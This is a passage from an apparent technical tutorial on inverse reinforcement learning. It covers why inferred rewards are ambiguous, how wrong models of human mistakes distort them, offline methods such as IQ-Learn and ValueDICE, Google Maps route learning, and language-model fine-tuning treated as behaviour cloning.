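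Scoring parts of runs is an easy mistake. With the shaped cart reward, a right turn on its own scores 2, while a complete run that delivers the parcel scores 0.9. Someone using the reward to find good moments in a log would pick the failures at J over successful runs.

Any of the equivalent rewards will do if the aim is only to act well in the same task. The ambiguity matters most when conditions change, which is also when inverse RL is supposed to have its main advantage over cloning, because a goal still applies.

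Evidence from people is limited on this point. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research that infers travellers' preferences from their routes and daily activities. It reports little evidence from actual interventions or from transferring rewards between road networks. It also warns that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict how travellers respond to a toll or closure. Potential shaping would not cause this, because it leaves those predictions unchanged. The reward may instead reflect things other than preferences, such as errors in the location data, routes that travellers did not know about, or the effects of congestion.

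## What an inferred reward assumes about human mistakes

A traveller who does not know about a shortcut will not take it. An inverse RL program that assumes the traveller knows every road will infer that they dislike the shortcut. This error comes from the choice model, not from potential shaping, and it can occur even when the analyst has resolved every other ambiguity in the reward.

### Wants, beliefs and errors

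In the original ten cart runs, five operators turned left at junction J and delivered their parcels, and five turned right into a dead end. Under the softmax model, the difference between the two Q-values is the logarithm of the ratio of left turns to right turns, log(5/5) = 0. The program therefore infers that the operators did not care whether the parcel arrived.

Recording which dock each cart came from replaces this error with another. All five operators from dock B turned left and all five from dock A turned right, so the program now infers that those from A wanted to reach the dead end. They may instead have wanted to deliver the parcel but believed that the customer was on the right, or known the way but mixed up the controls.

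The table compares these explanations, assuming that each operator follows the softmax rule and values their goal at 1.

| What the operators from A wanted | Why they turned right | Chance of turning right | What a program should do for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| to reach the dead end | they knew where it was | 73% | turn right |
| to deliver the parcel | they thought the customer was there | 73% | turn left |
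| to deliver the parcel | they mixed up the controls | 73% | turn left |

If the operators from B wanted to deliver and knew the way, each explanation gives the ten recorded turns a probability of 0.731¹⁰, or 4.4%. If the operators were indifferent, the probability would be only 0.1%, so the data are evidence against indifference. But the three explanations in the table always predict the same turns, so more runs of the same kind would never distinguish them.

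### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of this result. In the paper, a "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including any biases. A planner and a reward together explain a person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces it. Any reward can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

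Three extreme explanations are always available:

- The person is fully rational. The reward is 1 for whatever they do in each state and 0 for everything else, and they choose the highest immediate reward. The operators from A simply wanted to turn right.
- The person is fully anti-rational. The reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, and they choose the lowest. The operators hated turning right and did it for that reason.
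- The person is indifferent. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. In any successful explanation, running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three extreme explanations consist of that description and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest.

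Simplicity also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. Any sensible explanation can be changed by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before using it. The new explanation produces the same behaviour and is barely longer, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of what the original explanation implied.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express such steps briefly. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but only by already knowing the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the extreme ones, arguing that it must contain many details of human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is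 false, simplicity is an unreliable guide because a reward and its opposite are equally simple.

If a program assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, some reward that it cannot rule out would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to assume something about how people behave, which Armstrong and Mindermann agree is necessary. They call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and they often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Even a weak assumption can help. Assuming that people usually choose what they value more rules out the anti-rational explanation. But for the operators from A, this assumption combined with an accurate map implies that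 they wanted the dead end.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Counting the program's running time makes little difference, because the extreme explanations can run about as fast as a program that reproduces the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three but still allow a mixture of them, such as one in which the person is indifferent in half of the states and fully rational in the rest.

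Evidence other than behaviour is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her call is the same in both cases, but the procedure in her head is different. Reading that procedure would show which she wanted if the reader knew what each part of it stood for, which is hard to work out for a brain.

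An analyst could also ask the operators where they thought the customer was. Their answers would be good evidence, but using them means assuming that people remember and report their beliefs accurately. If the record is old, none of the operators may be available to ask.

A known bias can make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards are nearby, so an observer can't tell from their choice which reward is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. This helps only an analyst who knows the person is optimistic. An analyst who assumed the person was rational would conclude that they thought the reward was worth the danger.

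The theorem therefore does not rule out inverse RL, but the inferred reward depends on an assumption that we cannot test using the recordings. We need to know how wrong that assumption can be before the reward stops being useful.

### Which wrong choice models still work

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for three common choice models, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

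| Assumed choice model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with Q-values that assume the best possible behaviour afterwards | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | only a wrong value for how strongly the person responds to differences |
| Maximum entropy | some, but the condition has no simple description | only a wrong weight on the bonus for varied behaviour |
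| Perfect optimality | none | none; even a correct model does not determine the ranking |

In the first row, an operator takes the better of two actions 73% of the time, however much is at stake. The softmax model wrongly predicts that this operator will make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, but it still identifies the better action in every state.

The sizes of the inferred differences can be badly wrong, though. If delivering a parcel is worth 1 and avoiding a crash is worth 10, the program infers a difference of 1 for both. This matters when the program has to trade one goal against another, because it rates a policy that delivers the parcel and crashes as highly as one that does neither.

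The operators from A fail the condition in the first row because they took the worse turn every time. The softmax model allows for frequent mistakes, but not for mistakes that are more common than the correct action.

### Small errors in the discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions, even by the weaker standard. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how large the resulting error can be.

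Suppose a driver can go directly to a customer for a reward of 0, or stop at a café on the way and receive one reward on arriving there and another on leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 0 and then 1 are worth 0.9 in total. Rewards of 180 and then −199 are also worth 0.9, so the driver would stop at the café under either pair. With a discount factor of 0.91, the first pair is worth 0.91 and the second −1.09, so a program that uses 0.91 would stop at the café under the first pair and skip it under the second.

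Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards, which is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of unrelated rewards have a distance close to 0.5. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no choice model of the usual kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. The only condition on the task is that actions sometimes affect what happens next. Any error in the assumed transitions also rules out this guarantee. The person's discount factor is hard to match exactly, because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

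Small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can also reverse the inferred reward. A softmax operator turns left 50.25% of the time if left is worth 0.01 more than right, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. Telling these rates apart would take tens of thousands of choices. A wrong inference would reduce the operator's reward by only 0.01 per choice, but it would count as a complete reversal because the distance measure doesn't depend on the size of rewards.

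These are all worst-case results, so one troublesome pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards might help, as long as the true reward remains among them. For example, if only one step in the task earns a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it does not change which policy is best.

In the café example, a limit of 10 on the size of each reward excludes rewards of 180 and −199, but only if the analyst knows how strongly the driver responds to differences in value. If the analyst doesn't know this, the driver could have rewards of 9 and −9.95 and respond 20 times as strongly, which would produce the same behaviour.

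### People who change their minds

Standard inverse RL assumes that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first step of delay removes half of the reward's value and the second removes a third of what remains.

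*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

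People with the same reward and the same discounting can therefore behave in three ways. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person joins but then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never joins. Ordinary discounting can't explain the naive person's behaviour under the true reward, because joining without exercising costs 1 and achieves nothing. An analyst who assumed ordinary discounting and regularly saw this behaviour would infer that the person enjoys buying memberships.

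Knowing exactly how the person discounts solves only part of the problem. The two rewards below lead to the same behaviour in each type of person.

| | Buy | Exercise | Go home after buying | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 |
| Alternative | 14 | −46 | −30 | 30 |

A program that plans on the person's behalf would normally use ordinary discounting, so that its plans stay consistent over time. With γ = 0.9, joining and exercising is worth 8.9 under the true reward and −3.1 under the alternative, so the program would send the person to the gym under the first reward and home under the second.

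Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every task of limited length. Whatever the true reward is, another reward explains the same behaviour but has different best policies under ordinary discounting. The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step (0.5 here), and even then some tasks have the same problem.

### Learning biases and beliefs

A program could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming a particular one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Armstrong and Mindermann describe what appears to be an earlier version of the work, in which a flexible model of the planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person's systematic mistakes. This version assumes that people are close to noisily rational and that the program can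 learn the planner from labelled examples.

Such examples have to come from tasks where the analyst already knows the reward. For the cart, these could be training runs in which an instructor told everyone to deliver the parcel. Right turns by the people at A would then count as mistakes, and the program could look for the same mistakes in later runs. This would work only if people made the same mistakes in the later runs as in training.

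Economists have studied the related problem of inferring beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains why behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward, discount factor and beliefs about what actions do. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in a task with ten states and three actions, while the choice probabilities supply only 20 numbers.

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from the recorded transitions. This assumption is false for the operators from A, and it leads the analyst to conclude that they wanted the dead end.

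If the reward is known, the analyst can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By placing some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought serve direction affected their chances of winning. In the cart example, if everyone values a delivery at 1, an operator who turns right 60% of the time believes there is about a 70% chance that the customer is on the right.

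Experiments in changed environments could also help separate beliefs from preferences, but someone with a fixed record can use only the experiments it already includes.

### Using several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require the analyst to state only a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible, not a detailed model of mistakes. The program keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

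Suppose the rewards for left and right at J are not negative and add up to 1. If the operators from B fall short by at most 0.1, left must be worth at least 0.45. If the operators from A could fall short by as much as 1, their runs exclude nothing, and the true reward of 1 for left remains possible. But if the analyst assumes that the operators from A also fall short by at most 0.1, left must be worth between 0.45 and 0.55, which is almost the indifference reading again and excludes the true value of 1.

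People who make mistakes can still provide useful information. An operator who turns left 70% of the time falls short of the optimum by 0.3 if left is worth 1. If the shortfall is limited to 0.3, this operator's runs rule out every reward under which left is worth less than about 0.29.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require that the limits do not exclude the true reward. The first applies when some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the policy that is best under the true reward. Suppose the shares of time that the mixture and this policy spend on each state and action differ by 0.1 in total, and the mixture's average limit is 0.05. Then this policy falls short of the optimum by at most 0.15 under any remaining reward.

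The second guarantee requires demonstrators varied enough that, under any seriously wrong reward, at least one of them would exceed their limit. None of them has to be close to the best policy. The guarantee works best when the limits are tight.

The paper also constructs datasets on which maximum-entropy and ranking methods still have substantial error, even though the new method's error can be made as small as desired under the first guarantee. One reason is that likelihood-based methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people did often.

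In exchange, the analyst must supply the transitions and a reliable limit for each person, and the recordings don't contain these limits. The remaining rewards include one that is the same everywhere, so the program needs another rule to choose among them.

### The same mistakes in cloning and offline RL

Cloning copies a right turn at J whether or not it was a mistake. Offline RL doesn't require a theory of why the operators turned right, because the recorded rewards show that this earned 0. But it can detect only the mistakes that those rewards measure. If the operators turned right to avoid a dangerous crossing and the rewards counted only deliveries, offline RL would learn to take the dangerous route.

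Inverse RL may have an advantage when everyone made the same mistake. Suppose all ten operators had turned right because an old map showed the customer in that direction, and the programmer now has an accurate map as well as the recordings.

| Method | What it learns | What the cart does at J |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | people turn right | turns right |
| Offline RL | right earns 0; no results for left or straight | depends on how the method treats untried actions |
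| Inverse RL, assuming that the operators knew the real layout | people want to reach the dead end | turns right |
| Inverse RL, using the old map as the operators' beliefs | people want to reach the customer | turns left |

Only the last method reliably delivers the parcel, and it requires the analyst to have found the old map and to know that the operators relied on it.

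## Inferring a reward from a fixed dataset and using it

Most inverse RL programs start with a guessed reward, then repeatedly train a policy on it, compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrator's, and adjust the reward. The comparison depends on which situations the trained policy reaches, but a fixed dataset records only those that people reached. Methods for fixed data either predict which situations the policy would reach or rewrite the comparison so that it doesn't require this information.

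### Why GAIL needs new trials

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, is a well-known example of the loop. Like AIRL, it trains a policy against a discriminator, which tries to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, give its objective as:

min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))]

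D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step came from the policy. E_π averages over the policy's steps and E_demo over the demonstrator's recorded steps. If a pair (s, a) makes up 10% of the policy's steps and 30% of the demonstrator's, the best D(s, a) is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The policy's reward for the step is −log D, or 1.39. If the two shares were swapped, the reward would be 0.29, so the policy learns to do more of what the demonstrator does.

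The average E_π changes every time the policy does, so GAIL has to keep running new versions of the policy. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this takes about three million steps on simulated walking tasks. But GAIL can match an expert from a few demonstrations when cloning would need more. If a GAIL driving policy drifts towards the kerb, where the expert never went, the discriminator gives it a low reward and it learns to steer back, whereas a cloned policy gets no such signal.

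If GAIL's training succeeds completely, its discriminator D outputs ½ everywhere and every step earns the same reward. The final discriminator therefore can't be used to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

### A learned model in place of the environment

One way to avoid new trials is to learn a model of the dynamics from the log and run the policy in that model. The model will be wrong where data are scarce, so the program must keep the policy away from those areas.

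Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, call their version offline maximum-likelihood inverse RL. It has two levels:

- The upper level chooses reward parameters θ to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising E_demo[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].
- The lower level defines π_θ as the policy that earns the most inside the learned model, where each step is worth r_θ(s, a) + U(s, a) plus the entropy bonus for varied behaviour.

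U is negative, and more so where the model is less certain. In one version, several neural networks each predict a range for the next state, and U is minus the width of the widest range.

Solving the lower level completely for every θ would be too slow, so the algorithm improves the policy a little and then the reward a little. After training the model, it repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's Q-values inside the model, using the current reward and penalty.
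2. Form a new policy whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q).
3. Pick one of the demonstrator's recorded runs, and simulate one run of the new policy in the model.
4. Adjust θ to raise the reward on the recorded steps and lower it on the simulated ones.

Suppose a cart starts at the junction J. The reward for turning left is θ, which is initially 0, and the rewards for turning right and going straight are fixed at 0. Nobody in the dataset went straight, so that action has a penalty of −3. The Q-values for left, right and straight are 0, 0 and −3, and the new policy chooses these actions 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. If the recorded run turns left and the simulated run turns right, the recorded run has one more left turn, so with a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 0.1. In the next iteration, the policy turns left 51% of the time.

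The penalty also affects the inferred reward. Without it, a freely adjustable reward for "straight" would fall towards minus infinity, because nobody went that way. The penalty already makes the model predict that people rarely go straight, so a reward of 0 fits the record well. But this treats the operators as if they avoided whatever the log contains little data on. If they knew that the road led into a river, the inferred reward might not show how much they disliked going straight.

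Zeng and colleagues prove that the log needs to cover only the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. Halving the likelihood error caused by the learned model takes about four times as many recorded transitions. The guarantee is about how well the inferred reward predicts the demonstrator's actions, but by the shaping theorem, many different rewards predict them equally well.

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds caution into the reward. Its update raises the reward on expert steps and, by adjustable weights, on other well-supported recorded steps, and lowers it on steps that the policy generates inside the model. The policy then maximises this reward in the model, and tends to stay near the data.

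Yue and colleagues show that the policy's shortfall from the expert depends on the model's error where the policy goes, the difference between the policy's simulated steps and the recorded expert steps, and how well those recorded steps represent the expert. The model error is multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, an average model error of 0.001 can lower the policy's average reward by about 0.2 per step. A cautious reward is useful for training a policy, but its high values partly reflect where data are plentiful, so an analyst should not read it as a pure measure of preferences.

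### Reading a reward off a Q-function

In the softmax model, the Q-values determine both the policy and the reward. The reward for an action is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)], where V(s′) is the value of the next state. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use this to replace the contest between reward and policy with a search for one Q-function. IQ-Learn maximises:

E_demo[φ(Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)]

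The expression inside φ is the reward on a recorded step. Raising it makes the demonstrator's actions look good, while the term for the starting states s₀ keeps the values of other actions down. The program can estimate both terms from the log. φ discourages extreme rewards, for example by counting a reward of x as x − αx², where α is a small positive number.

With the true Q-values from the cart example, the formula gives "forward" at a dock a reward of 1.18 − 0.9 × 1.31 ≈ 0, which is correct. But shaped Q-values would explain the same choices, and φ selects among the possible sets by favouring small rewards. If α is very small, this gives rewards of 0.27 for left, −0.73 for right and 0 for forward. The difference between left and right is correct, but the individual values depend on φ, which was chosen for mathematical convenience.

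ValueDICE, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ofir Nachum and Jonathan Tompson published in 2020, matches the demonstrator's distribution of steps, as GAIL does. Its measure of the mismatch includes the average of a function x over the policy's own steps, which the log lacks. ValueDICE therefore writes x in terms of another function, ν:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the policy's next action. In the discounted sum of x over a run, the terms cancel: ν₀ − γν₁ + γν₁ − γ²ν₂ + … = ν₀. The average of x over the policy's steps therefore depends only on the starting states and the policy's first actions. ν acts as a Q-function, and −x is the reward. As in GAIL, this reward becomes constant once the policy matches the demonstrator.

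### Only one recorded next state

These methods have trouble when an action can have several results. They need the average value over all possible next states, but a log usually has only one next state for each action taken. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) points out that ValueDICE's objective is therefore unbiased only when each action always has the same result. IQ-Learn with a squared penalty has the same problem.

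Kang explains why the squared Bellman error, the squared difference between a Q-value and its target, is biased. Suppose an action with a reward of 0 leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, and γ is 0.9. The correct Q-value is 0.9, but the recorded targets are 0 and 1.8, so the average squared error is 0.81 even when Q is correct. This excess is γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Training can reduce it by wrongly assigning the two next states equal values.

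The empirical-risk approach, which Kang developed with Hema Yoganarasimhan and others and presented in the 2026 lecture note, corrects for this. It fits one Q-function with two losses:

- The log-loss on recorded actions determines how the Q-values within a state differ from one another.
- The Bellman error on the anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows, determines their overall level.

To remove the bias, the algorithm, GLADIUS, trains another function to predict the next state's value from the current state and action. In the example, this function's best prediction is 1, and its average squared error is also 1, which is the variance. Subtracting γ² × 1 = 0.81 from the Bellman error leaves the correct value, 0. GLADIUS alternates between improving the Q-function and this predictor.

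The predictor also removes the need for a separate transition model, because the reward for any well-covered action is its Q-value minus γ times the prediction. The result still depends on having the right reward for the anchor action.

### Keeping every reward that fits

A program can return the feasible set, which contains every reward that would explain the behaviour, instead of choosing one. Earlier work on feasible sets mostly let the learner interact with the environment and question the expert. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) defines a version for fixed data, where the learner cannot control what the data covers.

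Suppose the operators always turned left at J, for a reward of 1, and the analyst assumes that this was their best choice. Nobody went straight, so the log has no record of where that road leads. If it ends the run, any reward up to 1 for going straight is consistent with the behaviour. If it leads back to J, a cart could go straight and then turn left, earning the reward for going straight plus 0.9, so the reward for going straight can be at most 0.1.

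Rewards up to 0.1 explain the behaviour wherever the road leads, and rewards up to 1 explain it for at least one possible destination. An analyst who must not discard the true reward should therefore keep all rewards up to 1, while one who needs a reward that certainly explains the behaviour should use only those up to 0.1.

The paper gives two efficient algorithms, IRLO and PIRLO. PIRLO uses pessimism, which in offline RL means lowering the value of poorly known actions, but here means allowing for estimation error in the set's boundaries. The wider set therefore errs towards including too much and the narrower set towards including too little, a property called inclusion monotonicity. This protects against overconfidence, but a small dataset may leave a set too wide to be useful.

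### When the only data are expert runs

Without new trials or other information, many of these methods may have no advantage over cloning. Li and colleagues argue this about ValueDICE, which had beaten cloning on simulated walking tasks when trained on one expert run. When used offline, ValueDICE evaluates its policy only in states the expert visited, so unlike GAIL, it can't teach the policy how to return to those states from others.

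For tasks with finitely many states, Li and colleagues prove that the cloning policy is one of ValueDICE's optimal solutions if the discount factor is 0. They also prove that, when there is one recorded run, the cloning policy is the only optimal solution for a related method, which minimises the sum of absolute differences between the two distributions of steps. They expect the same of other adversarial methods, but their proofs do not cover ValueDICE with its usual discount factor.

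Li and colleagues attribute ValueDICE's good results to regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data and which the clone lacked. When they added weight decay, a common form of regularisation, cloning nearly matched the expert too. ValueDICE failed when they kept only some of the steps in the expert's run. They also note that the benchmark suits cloning, because actions have predictable results and the starting positions vary little.

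A similar argument applies to maximum-likelihood inverse RL. The logarithm of a policy's action probabilities can serve as its reward, so a method that can choose any reward ends up cloning. To do better than cloning, it must use information that cloning lacks or restrict the reward. This fits the lower bounds for non-interactive methods, which show that no such method can improve much on cloning's worst case using expert runs alone.

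### Adding data that show the dynamics

Runs by less skilled people can show what happens in states that the expert never visited. Yue and colleagues' OLLIE learns from such runs without a model of the dynamics. It trains a classifier to estimate a score for each step, which is the log of the step's share of the expert data divided by its share of all the data. A step that makes up 4% of the expert data and 1% of all the data scores log 4, or 1.39. OLLIE then estimates values from these scores and the recorded next states, and imitates all the data, giving more weight to valuable steps. A novice's steering correction may score badly, but it gains value if it leads back to a state where the expert's steps score well. Yue and colleagues report two- to fourfold improvements over earlier offline methods on many simulated tasks.

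Zeng and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots. The method learned the dynamics from a large extra dataset, which held either a million steps from a mediocre policy or those steps plus a million from an expert-level policy. Cloning and ValueDICE received only the expert runs, each 1,000 steps long. The table gives average total rewards.

| Robot and number of expert runs | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE, with expert-level extra data | Zeng and colleagues, with mediocre extra data | Zeng and colleagues, with expert-level extra data | Expert |
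|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1 | 844 | 2,418 | 3,071 | 1,751 | 3,366 | 3,534 |
| Hopper, 10 | 3,237 | 3,443 | 3,167 | 2,461 | 3,351 | 3,513 |
| HalfCheetah, 1 | 2,799 | −176 | 293 | 7,690 | 10,812 | 12,108 |
| HalfCheetah, 10 | 4,936 | 3,249 | 2,021 | 7,706 | 11,276 | 12,156 |
| Walker2d, 1 | 1,248 | 1,795 | 549 | 4,122 | 4,049 | 5,284 |
| Walker2d, 10 | 2,823 | 3,047 | 3,246 | 4,195 | 4,364 | 5,366 |

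On HalfCheetah, nine more expert runs hardly changed the new method's score, while better extra data raised it by about 3,000 points. Limited knowledge of the dynamics seems to have been the main constraint. On Hopper with ten expert runs, cloning outperformed the new method when the latter used mediocre extra data.

The comparison favours the new method, which had at least 100 times as much data as the clone. The clone may also have been weak, because regularised cloning did well in Li's tests on similar tasks with one run. CLARE had the extra data too, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it copies the mixture of all the data when expert runs are scarce. The demonstrators were trained programs, so these scores don't measure how well the methods infer what people want.

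The team also used an inferred reward to label a different dataset, and offline RL on those labels did about as well as running the full method on that dataset. This is a practical use for a log without scores. Both datasets came from the same robot with the same physics, so the test does not show whether the reward would work in a changed environment.

### Known dynamics and simple rewards

If the program is given the dynamics, it can compute where any policy would lead, including states outside the dataset. For example, a driving program given the effect of steering on the car's motion can steer back to the centre of the lane even if the expert never left it.

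Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculated how many expert runs inverse RL needs in this case, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's runs and the learned policy's, and compared it with the smallest divergence that any reward of this form could achieve. The excess falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs, so reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times as many runs. Earlier error bounds for inverse RL fell as 1/√n, which means 100 times as many runs for the same reduction, and grew with the square of the horizon. The new result holds even if no reward of this form explains the expert exactly, and in favourable cases it does not depend on the horizon.

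Foster's error bound for cloning also falls as 1/n, though it uses a slightly weaker measure of distance and assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's. Knowing the dynamics therefore doesn't make the error fall faster with more runs, but it does reduce how much must be learned. If drivers care only about time, tolls and turns, the program needs to estimate only three weights rather than learn what to do at every junction, as a clone must.

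### Route recommendation in Google Maps

Road navigation has both known dynamics and a fairly simple goal. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million recorded routes. They described their work as the largest published real-world study of inverse RL. Each of the 200 million states is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto the next one. The routes came from two weeks of trips by people using Google Maps navigation, excluding trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 stretches of road.

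The team learned a reward instead of a policy because a driver's best turn depends on the destination. A table of actions would need a separate version for each of millions of destinations, but one reward for each turn works for all of them. Google can calculate and store these rewards in advance, then answer each request with an ordinary route-finding algorithm. Potential shaping doesn't change which route is best, because without discounting it adds the same amount to every route between the same two points.

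Standard maximum-entropy inverse RL adds up the weights of all possible routes, including ones that loop, which can make training fail. If every road offers two onward turns, each with penalty c, the number of routes doubles with each step while the weight of each route is multiplied by exp(−c). The total weight is finite only if c is above log 2, or about 0.69. The team saw training become unstable when penalties came close to zero.

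Their own algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, uses the softmax rule for a set number of steps and then assumes the driver takes the best remaining route. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the standard method. The researchers suggest that people may also weigh many options nearby and plan less precisely further ahead.

The final reward combined a neural network with a separate adjustable number for each stretch of road, for a total of 360 million parameters. Training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. The team then compared the highest-reward routes with routes people took in a later period.

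| Driving routes worldwide | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Inverse RL | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The gain over the hand-tuned system was 6.8 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team tested in a smaller set of cities, the relative gain was 24%.

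Most of the gain came from the flexible reward. In tests on driving in nine cities, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of routes. The new algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple weighted sum of road features and 50.3% with the flexible reward. The standard maximum-entropy method reached 50.1% with the same reward. The results show that inverse RL is practical at this scale, but not that it predicts routes better than cloning, which the researchers did not test.

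Some of the numbers for individual roads correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the program learned a large bonus that cancelled the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open although posts blocked it, and the program learned a large penalty. These corrections improve the recommended routes, but they don't measure what drivers like. If someone removed the posts, the Spokane penalty would be wrong until the program trained on new trips.

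About half of the recommended routes still differ from the one the driver took. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that noisy and poor routes remain in the data and that the program will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. Rewards learned in one region also worked less well in others. The recorded drivers were using navigation, so some were probably following the app's suggestions. A match therefore does not always mean that the driver would have chosen that route without the app.

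## The same choice for language models

Language models are probably the most widespread use of cloning. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision process. The state is the prompt and all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state adds that token to the text. The model is the policy, because it gives a probability to every possible next token. The horizon is the maximum length of an answer.

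The transitions are known exactly. Adding "late" to "The parcel is" always gives "The parcel is late", whether or not anyone in the record wrote that. Inverse RL therefore doesn't need to estimate transitions. Each action also has only one possible result, so having just one recorded next state per action is no longer a problem for IQ-Learn. But this applies only within a single answer. In a conversation, the transition includes the other person's reply, which can't be calculated from the text.

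### Fine-tuning as cloning

Language models first train to predict the next token in a large collection of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on prompts paired with good answers, often written by people. Both stages minimise −log π(a | s) for each recorded token, which is behaviour cloning with log-loss. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as closely related to behaviour cloning.

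Imitating text avoids some of the difficulties of imitating a robot operator. Tokens are separate options, so the model does not average different answers, and it receives the earlier text, so it can learn choices that depend on that text. But text may omit things the writer knew, and usually omits their reasoning. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on pairs of four-digit numbers and their products, without the working, and it got only about 0.5% of new products right.

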